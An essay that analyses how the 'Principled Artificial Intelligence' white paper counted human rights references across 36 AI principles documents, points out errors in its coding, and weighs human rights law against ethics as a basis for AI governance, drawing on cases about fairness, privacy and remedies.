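# Human rights law in the "Principled Artificial Intelligence" report by Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues

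## What the report counted and which documents cite human rights

From about 2016, governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies published many sets of "AI principles", texts about how artificial intelligence in general ought to be developed, used and governed. Most are not law. Some appeal to ethics, some to human rights, and many to both. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues, compares 36 of these documents. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University, published it in January 2020, and readers have downloaded it about 31,000 times from SSRN, an online library of research papers. Most of the comparison concerns the content of the principles. A smaller part counts how many documents refer to human rights and how many build on them.

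Fjeld, the lead author, was then assistant director of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, which gives free legal help on technology and social justice. In an interview with the Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, she recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of new principles every other day. She noticed the same vocabulary recurring in the ones she collected, but she could not tell how similar they were and wanted "some kind of yardstick".

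Achten is the second of five authors, followed by Hannah Hilligoss, Adam Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar. She was a doctoral student in law at the University of Exeter and a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School in the spring of 2019. According to her Exeter profile page, *Nele Achten*, she "participated in a mapping exercise of AI principles" with the clinic. Her own research was on the duties of states to prevent and stop hostile cyber operations. She also had a master's degree in humanitarian and human rights law from Geneva and, according to a biography from the foundation ICT4Peace, had been a consultant for the rights organisation Access Now. The white paper does not specify who did which part of the work, so its findings belong to all five authors.

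### What international human rights law is

International human rights law consists of treaties that bind states to respect and protect people's rights, together with the rulings and official interpretations built on them. Its starting point is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. The UDHR lists basic rights, including privacy, free expression, work and equality before the law, but it is not a treaty. Two treaties of 1966 made most of these rights binding on the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and free expression, among others, while work and health come under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Lawyers call the three texts together the International Bill of Rights.

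*Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, an earlier Berkman Klein report by Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018), describes how the law has kept growing since then, as states ratify further treaties, official General Comments interpret what the treaties require, and national and international courts apply them to particular cases. Of the three founding texts, only the two covenants are strictly binding, although many lawyers now regard parts of the UDHR as binding custom. Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues refer to binding commitments in all three. Regions also have their own treaties, and the one relevant below is the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg.

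None of these treaties binds companies directly. The main text for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011. It says that states must protect people against abuses by business and that companies should respect human rights, which includes identifying and preventing harm their activities may cause. A government that mentions human rights in its AI principles is therefore referring to duties it already has, while a company is adopting a standard it was not legally required to follow.

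### How the team counted

Fjeld and colleagues chose their 36 documents for variety and influence rather than at random, so their percentages cannot be generalized to AI principles at large. In *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, Hannah Hilligoss (2019) presented a draft of the work in June 2019 and explained that the team was collecting up to 80 data points on each document, including who had issued it, when, and for what audience and part of the world.

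Team members read and coded the documents by hand, sorting what they found into 47 principles, which they grouped under eight themes: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, accountability, human control of technology, transparency and explainability, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. The last theme, for example, covers the principles that AI should benefit society, that it should serve human values and human flourishing, and that people should have access to the technology.

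The team recorded references to human rights separately from the report's eight themes. This makes sense because the themes describe what a document asks for, while a reference to human rights concerns the authority it appeals to. A company can promise privacy and fair treatment, both of which human rights law protects, without mentioning rights. The team would then code its document under two themes but record no human rights reference. The count therefore measures explicit appeals to human rights, and a low score does not mean that a document neglects the interests those rights protect.

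The team used two codes. A *human rights reference* is any mention of human rights or of a related international document, however brief. Even a mention of the Sustainable Development Goals counts. These are 17 aims that UN member states adopted in 2015, on matters such as hunger, schooling and clean energy. They overlap with human rights in subject but create no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The second code, *human rights framework*, is much more demanding and applies to a document that uses human rights as the basis for its further principles.

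### What they found

Of the 36 documents, 23 (64%) refer to human rights. Five of those (14% of all the documents) use human rights as a framework, and the other 18 mention them without building on them. The 64% figure is roughly similar to the result of a later Council of Europe review of 116 documents, which found that slightly more than half explicitly recommended promoting human rights or warned against violating them.

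| Who issued the document | Documents | Refer to human rights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Government | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Intergovernmental organisation | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Multistakeholder group | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Private sector | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| All | 36 | 23 | 64% |

Access Now wrote one of the five framework documents, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and was behind another, the Toronto Declaration of May 2018, with Amnesty International. Achten had worked for Access Now, but both texts are so plainly about human rights law that any coder would have put them in this category. The Toronto Declaration illustrates the code well because the whole document depends on human rights. It starts from the existing right to equality and non-discrimination, describes how machine learning systems might violate that right, and sets out what states and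 companies would have to do about it, including providing effective remedies for the people harmed.

Seven of the eight private-sector documents mention human rights, the highest share of any group, but none is among the five that derive their principles from human rights.

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues had expected companies to cite human rights less often than they did, and governments more often. This was reasonable, since human rights treaties bind states. The UN Guiding Principles probably explain part of the result for companies. Businesses had had several years to get used to this standard, which was written for them, by the time these documents appeared, and a large company with a human rights policy can reuse its wording. Hilligoss notes that some government principles are one part of an overall national AI strategy. Such a strategy also has to cover research, industry and public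 services, and the people who write it may consider human rights another ministry's responsibility. Length should have had the opposite effect, though. If one mention is enough, a strategy of over a hundred pages has far more chances to include one than a single page of company principles, yet the government documents still cited human rights least often.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the company figure encouraging, as a sign that private companies were not looking only to profit, "at least on paper", and thought the government figure showed that advocates still had work to do. The second reading is better supported. It is at least odd for a government's AI principles to omit human rights law that already binds it. But a company's mention of human rights may be no longer than a clause and takes little effort to include, and the report's coding does not distinguish a token mention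 from a serious one.

The groups are also very small, so one document more or less changes the private-sector share by more than twelve percentage points. Companies and governments together account for 21 documents, 13 of which refer to human rights. If those 13 references had fallen among the 21 by chance, the eight company texts would have received seven or more of them about 7% of the time. That is unusual, but not unusual enough to support much theory, and because the documents were not drawn at random, even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

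References to human rights did not become more common over time. By contrast, the documents that covered all eight themes tended to be the more recent ones, which the authors took as a sign that the conversation was beginning to converge. That convergence does not seem to have included citing human rights. But nearly all the documents date from the three or so years up to 2019, a short period in which to look for a trend.

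### Problems in the coding

The share of documents counted as referencing human rights rose considerably between the draft and the final version. In June 2019 the dataset held 32 documents, and Hilligoss reported that "just under half" of them, so at most 15, referenced human rights. Seven months later, 23 of 36 documents did. Four additional documents could have raised the count to 19 at most. If the team kept all of the first 32, it must have reclassified at least four of them. If it instead replaced some, it must have added at least eight new documents that cite human rights and dropped at least four old ones.

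A change in the coding seems the more likely explanation. The count would rise in this way if the team first looked for the words "human rights" and later decided to accept related documents, including the Sustainable Development Goals. That decision would be legitimate, but roughly a sixth to a third of the final 23 would depend on it, and a reader who wants to know how many documents take human rights seriously would have decided differently.

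A second problem is that the team counted one text twice in the smallest group in the table, the three intergovernmental documents. These are the AI principles of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries), those of the G20 group of large economies, and a charter on AI in the courts from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong. In June 2019 the G20 adopted, word for word, the principles that the OECD had agreed a month earlier. There is a case for listing both, since two endorsements carry more political weight than one, but they are only one observation of how often the writers of principles think to mention human rights.

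Under the shared text, those who develop and run AI should respect human rights, so the team presumably coded both versions as referring to human rights. The table shows such references in two of the three intergovernmental documents. If the team did code both versions that way, the document without a reference is the Council of Europe's charter.

This would be a strange result. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted the charter in 2018. According to the Council of Europe, CEPEJ holds in the charter that AI in the justice system must comply with fundamental rights, particularly those guaranteed in the European Convention on Human Rights. Respect for fundamental rights is the first of the charter's five principles, according to CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023). Elsewhere in their white paper, Fjeld and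 colleagues cite the charter as calling for human rights impact assessments, which are studies of whose rights a system may affect and how to prevent the harm. Perhaps the phrase "fundamental rights", which European lawyers often use where others write "human rights", misled a coder.

That the charter is the missing document is an inference from the totals. The count is wrong either way, because all three intergovernmental documents refer to human rights and the team counted only two. Correcting this raises the intergovernmental figure from two thirds to 100%. The overall figure changes little, to 24 of 36 documents (67%), or 23 of 35 (66%) if the duplicate is also removed.

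France's national AI strategy, a report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, is correctly coded as one of the six government documents that refer to human rights. Yet in 2018 Raso and colleagues cited it, along with India's national strategy, as an example of governments taking an ethics-based approach, meaning one that derives principles from moral values and not from legal rights. They added in a footnote that both papers run to more than a hundred pages and "barely mention the concept of human rights". Hilligoss was an author of both Berkman Klein reports, which do not contradict each other because the later one counts even a bare mention. The French strategy and the Toronto Declaration therefore each add one to the total of 23.

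## The case for basing AI principles on human rights law

### The authors' own argument

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues argue only briefly for basing AI principles on human rights law. They start by arguing that a set of principles on its own is "unlikely to be more than gently persuasive", and that its effect depends on the laws, policies and working practices around it.

Human rights law was already in place when the first AI principles appeared. It has settled concepts that people can use to judge a new technology, and courts and UN committees already apply them. Fjeld and colleagues think these mechanisms "may well provide useful input" when somebody has to decide what "privacy" or "fairness" requires in a given case, or when two principles in the same document conflict.

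Principles documents, in turn, add what is specific to AI. The UDHR does not mention training data or how to explain a decision made by software. Human rights bodies that now face such questions can look at how companies, governments and campaigners have answered them. Lane's *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* discusses this contribution and notes that support for building on human rights law has grown among academics and practitioners.

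This is a modest claim, and the white paper does not test it. A test would compare documents that use a human rights framework with those that do not, either in their content or in what happened after people adopted them. Hilligoss wrote in 2019 that the project grew partly out of wondering how an ethical or a human rights framing affected a document's content. The white paper counts the framings and describes the content, but does not answer that question.

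"Principled Artificial Intelligence" treats human rights and ethics as intertwined and doesn't ask anyone to choose between them. Fjeld and colleagues draw on "digital constitutionalism", an idea from Urs Gasser, then the Berkman Klein Center's executive director. He and two co-authors had used the term for the many charters and "internet bills of rights" whose writers tried to set out rights online and to limit the power of states and companies there. Most of those texts had no legal force and many mixed moral and legal language, much like AI principles. The comparison helps explain why Fjeld and colleagues put ethical and rights-based documents in one dataset, because the writers of both kinds announce norms in the hope that institutions with real power will adopt them.

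### Agreed norms and binding duties

Other writers make stronger claims for human rights. In their 2018 report, Raso and colleagues wanted the debate on AI ethics to include human rights, which they called a universally accepted framework for judging AI's effects on people and remedying harm. Three of the five, Raso, Hilligoss and Vivek Krishnamurthy, went further in a blog post that the Berkman Klein Center promoted on its website. They argued that human rights deserve "pride of place" among the guides to developing AI. Hilligoss also co-wrote "Principled Artificial Intelligence", which makes a more cautious claim.

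Kate Jones made the most detailed case in a 2023 paper for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. She argues that people working on AI governance have wrongly overlooked human rights, and reports that only around 15% of the principles documents that mention human rights use them as a framework. That figure looks like a mistake, because it matches the share among all the documents in the white paper. Among those that mention human rights, the share is 22%, which still supports her point.

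A third version of the case comes from AI researchers at Google, DeepMind, the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute DAIR. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) worry that a small number of mostly Western teams build their own values into systems that people use everywhere, often without noticing that they have chosen any values.

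All three versions begin with the question of agreement. Jones points out that ethics is a branch of philosophy with many competing versions, so a company can pick the one that suits it. She quotes Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". In the 1940s, she notes, many people supported "human rights" without agreeing on what the phrase meant, and it took worldwide consultation, expert drafting and political compromise to produce the UDHR and later the two covenants. Jones sees no evidence that a global agreement on AI ethics would come more easily, and thinks relations between states are now too poor for them to try. This seems the best practical argument for human rights law, because even someone who could design a better list of values would have to get nearly two hundred governments to accept it.

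Prabhakaran and colleagues look for agreement among moral traditions as well as governments. They want an "overlapping consensus", a set of norms that people with different beliefs can each support for their own reasons, and they consider human rights the most promising candidate. The committee that drafted the UDHR had members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union as well as the Western powers. Scholars have found support for the same ideas in African, Islamic and Confucian thought, and people have claimed these rights for themselves in indigenous movements and during the Arab Spring.

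They also answer the charge that human rights are a Western export or a tool of empire. They concede that Western governments have sometimes used human rights selectively for their own ends, but reply that anti-colonial movements used them against Western governments and that people from the global South helped build the institutions that enforce them. Some critics object that morality varies between cultures, and they respond with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which holds that human rights respond to threats that modern states and markets now pose almost everywhere. They accept the further objections that human rights leave out collective goods and animals and, like Jones, claim only that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI, not that it is sufficient.

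These replies show that human rights are less parochial than the unexamined values of one research team, but they help less with a product that has to work in many countries. Human rights law leaves governments some discretion, which European lawyers call the margin of appreciation. According to Jones, governments have no discretion over torture, a little over general bans on protest, and more over whether to punish protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. That flexibility probably made the agreement possible, but it also means a company running one content filter worldwide will not find a single answer in the law.

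Another argument for using human rights law is that its treaties legally bind states. Raso and colleagues add that a state keeps its obligations when it hands a public service to a private contractor. This matters for AI because public bodies often buy their systems from companies. A government still has a duty not to discriminate when a vendor wrote the software.

Some of these duties are stricter than others. States must guarantee civil and political rights, such as privacy and a fair trial, as soon as they ratify the covenant that contains them. They need only realise economic and social rights, such as work and health, progressively, as far as their resources allow. Raso and colleagues admit that this makes it much harder to tell when AI has harmed these rights. If automation puts thousands of people out of work, the state has a duty to protect their right to work, but nobody can say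 with much confidence what the company that sold the software should do.

### Applying "fairness" and "privacy" to a case

An example helps in judging the claim about interpretation in "Principled Artificial Intelligence." Among the 47 principles the report identifies, one is that data should be representative and high-quality, and another is that people should consent to the use of their data. Many documents contain something like both, but the two can conflict when someone tries to check a system for bias.

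Jones's Chatham House chapter on principles describes an algorithm that the Austrian public employment service began using in 2020 to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work again. Critics said it discriminated by gender and disability, among other things, and the service suspended it while legal challenges went ahead. Suppose a similar office has adopted both principles. To find out whether its software treats disabled jobseekers unfairly, the office needs to know which jobseekers are disabled, but many have not agreed to share health data for that purpose.

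Human rights lawyers would treat fairness as a question of discrimination, for which they have definitions. Direct discrimination means treating people differently on a prohibited ground, such as sex or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and has no objective justification. For example, if the software marks down every applicant with a long gap between jobs, it will disadvantage people who have been seriously ill more than others. The office would then have to justify the rule, perhaps by showing that gaps predict who needs help and that no less harmful measure works as well. Raso and colleagues would also measure the AI's effect on human rights against how human caseworkers decided who got help before the software arrived, since the caseworkers may have been worse.

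Privacy is not an absolute right, so the office may limit it if the limit passes a test. Jones illustrates the test with the right of peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant on civil and political rights, asks whether anyone has interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate purpose. The last part, which lawyers call proportionality, also requires that the limit do no more harm than good.

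Collecting health data interferes with privacy. Checking for discrimination is a legitimate aim, and the office could find or create a legal basis for it. The office would probably have to change its plan to meet the necessity requirement, because it does not need a health record for every jobseeker inside the ranking system. A sample would be enough, if the office kept it apart from the ranking data, used it only for the audit and then deleted it. Those conditions match the specific purposes, limited storage and extra protection for sensitive information that Jones says privacy already requires.

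Both principles still hold in a narrower form, and another lawyer could check each step. But the method does not determine how large a gap between disabled and other jobseekers is too large. Jones accepts that courts may have to take more account of statistics and adopt more standardised thresholds. Yuval Shany, a law professor who once chaired the Human Rights Committee, also sees a lack of detail, but more broadly. He finds no human rights norms for AI at a level between the broad treaty and the individual case, and warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to extend old treaties to new problems. The philosopher Cansu Canca doubts that human rights law can settle conflicts between values at all. In this example it settles much of what the office has to decide, but not everything, and "useful input" seems a fair description.

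### Companies and remedies

For companies, the argument depends on the UN Guiding Principles, mainly on what they call due diligence, the work of finding and preventing harm. A company should continue this work after releasing a product. Its responsibility extends to harm it did not cause but is directly linked to through a business relationship. Raso and colleagues observe that AI is the first transformative technology to mature since the UN adopted the Guiding Principles. AI companies therefore cannot say, as inventors of earlier technologies could, that nobody had told them to consider human rights.

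Some companies had made human rights commitments before most AI principles existed. By 2018 eleven belonged to the Global Network Initiative, whose members promise human rights due diligence and undergo an independent assessment every two years. That is a more serious commitment than a sentence in a principles document, but it covers only free expression and privacy. It leaves out equality and work, which AI also affects. In her Chatham House chapter on processes, Jones similarly complains that some ethics-based impact assessments deal mainly with data management, fairness and procedure. An assessor who starts from the full list of human rights at least has to consider the others and give a reason for setting any aside.

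Raso and colleagues acknowledge that due diligence fails in some cases. Small, young companies often do not know they are expected to do it. A developer may sell a general tool that customers then train on their own data, leaving the developer too far from its use to foresee the harm. Some systems are so complex that even their makers cannot predict the output. The duties themselves are also unsettled. According to an abstract in International Law Reporter (2026), Mando Rachovitsa treats the rules for companies and other non-state actors as still developing in a 2025 book chapter on AI and human rights.

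Jones finds ethics most lacking at the last step, remedy, meaning what a person can get after the harm has happened. In the remedies chapter of her Chatham House paper, she notes that "accountability" in AI principles often means impact assessments, audits or oversight, and that many sets of principles offer the injured person nothing. No court awards compensation for a breach of ethics, but under the Guiding Principles states must give victims of abuse by business access to an effective remedy, and companies should help to repair harm that they have caused. She also recommends in the paper that companies set up a way for people to seek a remedy when they are dissatisfied with a decision that AI made or informed.

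A right to a remedy is of little use to someone who does not know they have been wronged. Raso and colleagues imagine a person who applies to ten lenders. Seven refuse, some of them using a discriminatory algorithm, and three agree. The applicant can still get a loan, so she may never suspect discrimination. If she does, she has to prove what happened inside software protected by trade secrets, and the case may cost more than she could win. Courts and complaints schemes also deal better with serious harm to a few people than with slight harm to very many, which AI can easily cause. Human rights law therefore offers a formal right to a remedy that most principles lack, but how often a victim could use it is much less certain.

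### What the framework documents demand

Basing a document on human rights law makes a difference to its demands on remedy, as the five framework documents show. The Toronto Declaration, for example, has separate duties for states and companies. States should make clear who is legally responsible for decisions made with machine learning, and should provide victims of discrimination with remedies that can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the discrimination will not happen again. Companies should create clear and independent processes for redress and name the people who run them. These duties are more precise than a general promise of accountability, because a person with a complaint can tell where to take it.

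Access Now's *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is the only one of the 36 documents that calls for open public procurement. A government buying an AI system should publish the system's purpose and goals, let the public comment, and seek out the groups the system may affect. Access Now links this to the UN Guiding Principles, under which states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with. It is sensible to do this before the purchase, because a public body has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract, and critics can change a system more easily before an office depends on it.

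Framework documents also limit when AI systems may be used. Under the Toronto Declaration, a company should not deploy a system if the risk of discrimination is too high or if it cannot reduce that risk. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, from The Public Voice coalition, contain a "termination obligation", which requires an institution to shut down its system if human control is no longer possible.

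These demands are stronger than those in most principles documents, but human rights law may not be the reason. Three of the five framework documents come from civil society. An organisation that campaigns against abuses by governments and companies will want compensation, open contracts and shutdown rules whether or not it uses the language of human rights, and it has no products to protect. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, also makes strong demands, including a ban on an AI arms race and a device in each system to record its decisions. Yet Prabhakaran and colleagues list its principles among the civil society documents that discuss risks to human rights without adopting the human rights framework.

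Organizations can also refuse to support harmful AI without adopting the framework. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, opposes in its tenets any development or use of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Its document is not among the five. The tenet does not specify who decides that a use is a violation or what happens next.

The choice of vocabulary also seems to depend on who is writing. Prabhakaran and colleagues reviewed 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAT*, a leading academic conference on fairness in AI. One research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship. Another twelve papers used the phrase "human rights" without discussing it further. The researchers think civil society groups prefer the language of rights because a "rights-holder" can make demands with an authority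 that a "consumer" or "stakeholder" lacks. If so, groups that already intend to make demands will tend to choose this language, and comparing their documents with those of companies will exaggerate the framework's effect.

Human rights law probably has some effect. The Toronto Declaration divides duties between states and companies along the lines of the Guiding Principles, and Access Now based its argument on procurement on the same standard. The law plausibly shaped both demands, even if the campaigners would have demanded something anyway. To separate the law's influence from the campaigners' own, we would need a company or government that had based its principles on human rights law with the same care, and no company in the dataset had done so.

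## The case for ethics and the limits of human rights law

### When two rights conflict

In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019), founder of the AI Ethics Lab, replied to the 2018 report by Raso and colleagues. She thinks lawyers overrate the UDHR and underrate ethics. People agree on the declaration's thirty articles because the articles are general. They agree about ethics at that level too, since hardly anyone denies that health, education, justice and control over one's own life are valuable. Disputes start when two of these values conflict and somebody has to give up part of one, and she argues that the UDHR has no rule for settling them.

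She takes her example from the 2018 report itself. AI that helps doctors diagnose disease serves the right to life and the right to an adequate standard of living, among others, but developers need patients' data to build it, which threatens privacy. Raso and colleagues list the rights on each side but do not say whether anyone should build the system.

Sometimes engineers can avoid the conflict by training the system in a way that keeps patients' records private. Canca agrees that they should, but nobody needs the UDHR to reach that conclusion. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much overall good they do, would favour a system that gives people both the privacy and the better diagnosis they want. A Kantian, who holds that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means, would require consent before anyone used private information, and would also want to help people stay healthy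 enough to pursue their own ends.

The case is harder when full respect for privacy would delay the system while patients suffer or die. She thinks the UDHR offers no way to proceed here, whereas each ethical theory does. The utilitarian would look for the arrangement that does the least harm overall. People might dispute exactly where to draw the line, but they would know what they were trying to measure. The Kantian would first have to work out what privacy covers. If a hospital removes the names from its records, and only a sophisticated attack could link them back to patients, it is unclear whether using the records without consent wrongs anyone. Someone who started from social justice would look at how the decision affected different parts of society, for instance whether the data came from poor patients and the benefits went to rich ones.

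This is a fair description of how ethicists work, but Canca does not choose among the three theories, and they can give different answers. If using the records without consent led to enough extra diagnoses, a utilitarian would use them, while a strict Kantian might still refuse. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, considers the utilitarianism popular among AI scientists fatally flawed, because it would justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. A hospital would have to settle this disagreement before it could use any of the theories. This is the "mine against yours" problem that Alston complained about.

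### Proportionality in the same case

A human rights lawyer would reply that the objection concerns only the UDHR, not the law that grew out of it. Canca goes from the UDHR to national laws and leaves out the covenants, the regional treaties, and the courts and committees that apply them. Even the UDHR addresses conflicts, since Article 29 allows legal limits on rights to secure the rights of others and to meet the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare. That wording is very loose, but courts have since developed the much tighter test of proportionality. For trade-offs between rights in EU law, Sartor's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2020) points to the version of this test in Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

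Suppose a public health service wants to train a cancer-detection system on the records of two million patients without asking each of them. The patients have a right to privacy, but they may also have a right to the system. Sartor, a legal theorist in Italy, argues that if people have a right to adequate care, and AI is the most effective and affordable way to catch a cancer early, they have a right to its use. Shany also cites the little-known right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

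A court would begin with legality. A law has to permit this use of the records, in terms clear enough for patients to tell who may see them and why. If the health service is relying on an internal memo, it loses the case at this point, however good the system is. The court would then consider the aim. Protecting health is a legitimate reason to limit privacy, but raising money by selling the records to insurers probably is not.

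The service must then show that the limit is necessary: that the records help detect cancer and that no less intrusive method would work as well. Engineers might be able to remove the names, train on a tenth of the records, or use only volunteers. But volunteers may differ from other patients, and a system trained on them could miss cancers in groups that didn't volunteer, so asking for consent is not necessarily better. If privacy is limited, Shany would often expect safeguards in return, such as anonymised data, a restriction to one purpose and continuing review of the system's performance.

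The last step is to compare the gain with the harm. If a system trained on anonymised records finds 900 of every 1,000 cancers and one trained on full records finds 910, the court has to decide whether the ten extra detections justify the risk that someone will leak or misuse the records of two million people. The test doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so the judges have to make a moral judgment about how bad the exposure is and how much the detections matter.

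They will already have made others. At the necessity step, they had to decide whether 900 was close enough to 910 to count as working "as well". Before that, they had to decide whether using anonymised records interferes with privacy at all, the Kantian's question. Daniel Munro, in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* (2019), finds the same difficulty in Article 12 of the UDHR, which forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy. If a city warns people that it will track their movements in a public square but does not ask for their consent, reasonable people can disagree about whether the interference is arbitrary.

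So the law does not replace moral reasoning, but it does give the hospital some guidance. The court could reject secret use, sale to insurers and needlessly identifiable records before weighing any competing interests. It would also expect the health service to justify intruding on privacy, whereas a utilitarian would not start with a presumption in privacy's favour. Article 52 also requires any limit to respect the "essence" of the right. A Dutch court used this method in 2020 to assess SyRI, a tool for detecting welfare fraud.

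The remaining question may not have a single best answer. Tasioulas argues that when several values conflict, some decisions are clearly worse than others, but there may be no best one among the rest. Two courts could then disagree about the ten extra detections without either being mistaken. Canca similarly expects ethics to produce a set of justifiable actions, so her claim that it has a clear advantage in hard cases looks too strong.

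### Wrongs that violate no right

Proportionality helps only where somebody's right is at stake. Munro, citing the philosopher Mathias Risse, observes that human rights cover property and basic needs but offer little guidance on how much inequality a society should allow. If AI made a few companies enormously rich while everyone else kept a decent minimum, many people would object, but they might struggle to name a right that anyone had violated. Tasioulas also points to environmental damage, and to values such as mercy and solidarity, which matter even though nobody has a right to them.

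According to Sartor, a duty creates rights if harm to one particular person is enough to breach it. A ban on face recognition in public squares would create rights, because the police would wrong each person they scanned. A general duty to make AI environmentally friendly would not, because a company can breach it without affecting anyone in particular.

One reply is that the law can add new rights. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022, which answers part of the objection. But many human rights lawyers fear "rights inflation", in which every new right makes the others count for less, and mercy would hardly be mercy if people could claim it as a right. Admitting the gap, as Jones does, is more convincing. The objection then applies only to the view that human rights should be the whole of AI ethics.

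### Harm to groups

Harm to groups is a more serious problem, because it involves privacy and discrimination, which human rights law does try to cover. Fjeld and colleagues note that the French national strategy calls for collective rights over data. In its English text, AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, Villani's team point out that one piece of data can reveal things about several people, and they wonder whether "personal data" still means anything. Their examples include statistics that lead police to patrol some districts more than others, which can discriminate against residents even if nobody has looked at any individual's file.

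Consent does not help much here. In Luminate's *The Data Delusion*, Martin Tisné argues that a person who refuses to join Facebook is still exposed, because companies can learn about her from everyone around her who has joined. He wants collective data rights alongside individual ones, modeled on non-discrimination law, which protects groups as well as individuals. In an interview for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Data Delusion*, he also worried that lawsuits over such harms would fail because they depend on individual experience. One of his examples was Richard Lloyd's claim against Google on behalf of iPhone users. The UK Supreme Court blocked that claim in 2021 because Lloyd had not tried to prove what harm any individual had suffered.

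Su (2022) takes the criticism further in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*. When a British man challenged police use of face recognition, his right to private life could restrain the police but not the trade in personal data that makes such technology so common. She also cites research finding that lawsuits over social rights in the global South have tended to help the middle and upper classes more than the poor.

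Su also gives two examples on the other side. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to change their institutions after violations of the right to life or the ban on torture, so one person's case can improve conditions for many. Her other example is weaker. Canadian regulators ruled in 2021 that the company Clearview AI had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance with its face recognition, but they applied Canadian privacy statutes, not human rights treaties. Still, if a state can meet its duty to protect privacy by passing and enforcing such statutes, human rights law does not prevent it from protecting groups in the same way.

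### Companies, and the use they make of human rights

Private companies develop most AI, and since human rights treaties do not bind them directly, people depend on states to regulate them. The EU did so in 2024 with a directive on corporate due diligence that builds on the UN Guiding Principles, and the Council of Europe's AI convention also works through states. This gives people little protection when their own government violates their rights. Su mentions SenseNets, a face recognition company whose products the Chinese government has used to monitor Uighur Muslims. She sees no clear legal remedy for the Uighurs beyond turning public opinion against the practice.

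A treaty that bound companies directly would help, but Shany describes efforts to conclude one as "so far, futile". He also finds that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies, which do not specify which rights apply to which products. According to Shany, these companies also tend not to offer an independent complaints procedure.

Su also sees a danger when companies do take up human rights. Assessors turn rights into indicators because these are easy to monitor, and a company can then treat a good score as the goal. After UN investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, the company commissioned a human rights impact assessment. By her account, the assessors found that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human rights harm there. Two researchers, Mark Latonero and Aaina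 Agarwal, judged that the assessment did not adequately address the most important effects. A company can use such an assessment to defend itself against people it has harmed, and the assessors may never consider whether anyone should have built the system at all.

Su's example of the Canadian mining company Nevsun is less convincing. In 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour at its Bisha mine in Eritrea "remote". Five years later the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the company in Canada. But the auditor's remark was about child labour, and the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case may even help the lawyers' side, since the workers relied partly on international human rights norms and the company's favourable audit did not block their suit. Su still prefers human rights law to corporate ethics codes, although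 she thinks it may be no stronger in some cases.

### Ethics as more than self-regulation

Companies have also made use of the word "ethics". Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, blames the technology industry for spreading the idea that ethics means self-regulation. He argues that it did so partly by publishing codes of abstract principles and hiring in-house ethicists, to hold off stricter rules. Critics who dismiss ethics as toothless have accepted the industry's definition. In the older sense he uses, ethics is about how to live and what we owe to others, and legislators cannot decide whether to ban face recognition without taking a view on both.

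This answers a good deal of Jones and Alston's criticism of ethics, because much of it is about company codes. It does not answer Jones's point about remedies, since people cannot get compensation under a law until a parliament passes it, however sound the moral argument for it is.

Sartor distinguishes between how people ought to use AI, what the law requires of them, and what it should require. Advertising that exploits a consumer's weaknesses may be unethical but legal, and legislators may decide that a ban would be too hard to enforce. An online platform may have a moral duty to act against all hate speech, but if the law required this under threat of heavy fines, the platform would probably remove legitimate speech too. Ethicists can therefore guide conduct that the law should not regulate, and can argue for changes to the law. They can also learn from the many cases in which courts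 have worked out what privacy or free speech means in practice. A company could misuse this distinction by claiming that every awkward question belongs to ethics. Sartor recognises this danger and insists on law wherever only enforcement will stop abuse.

### New rights for AI

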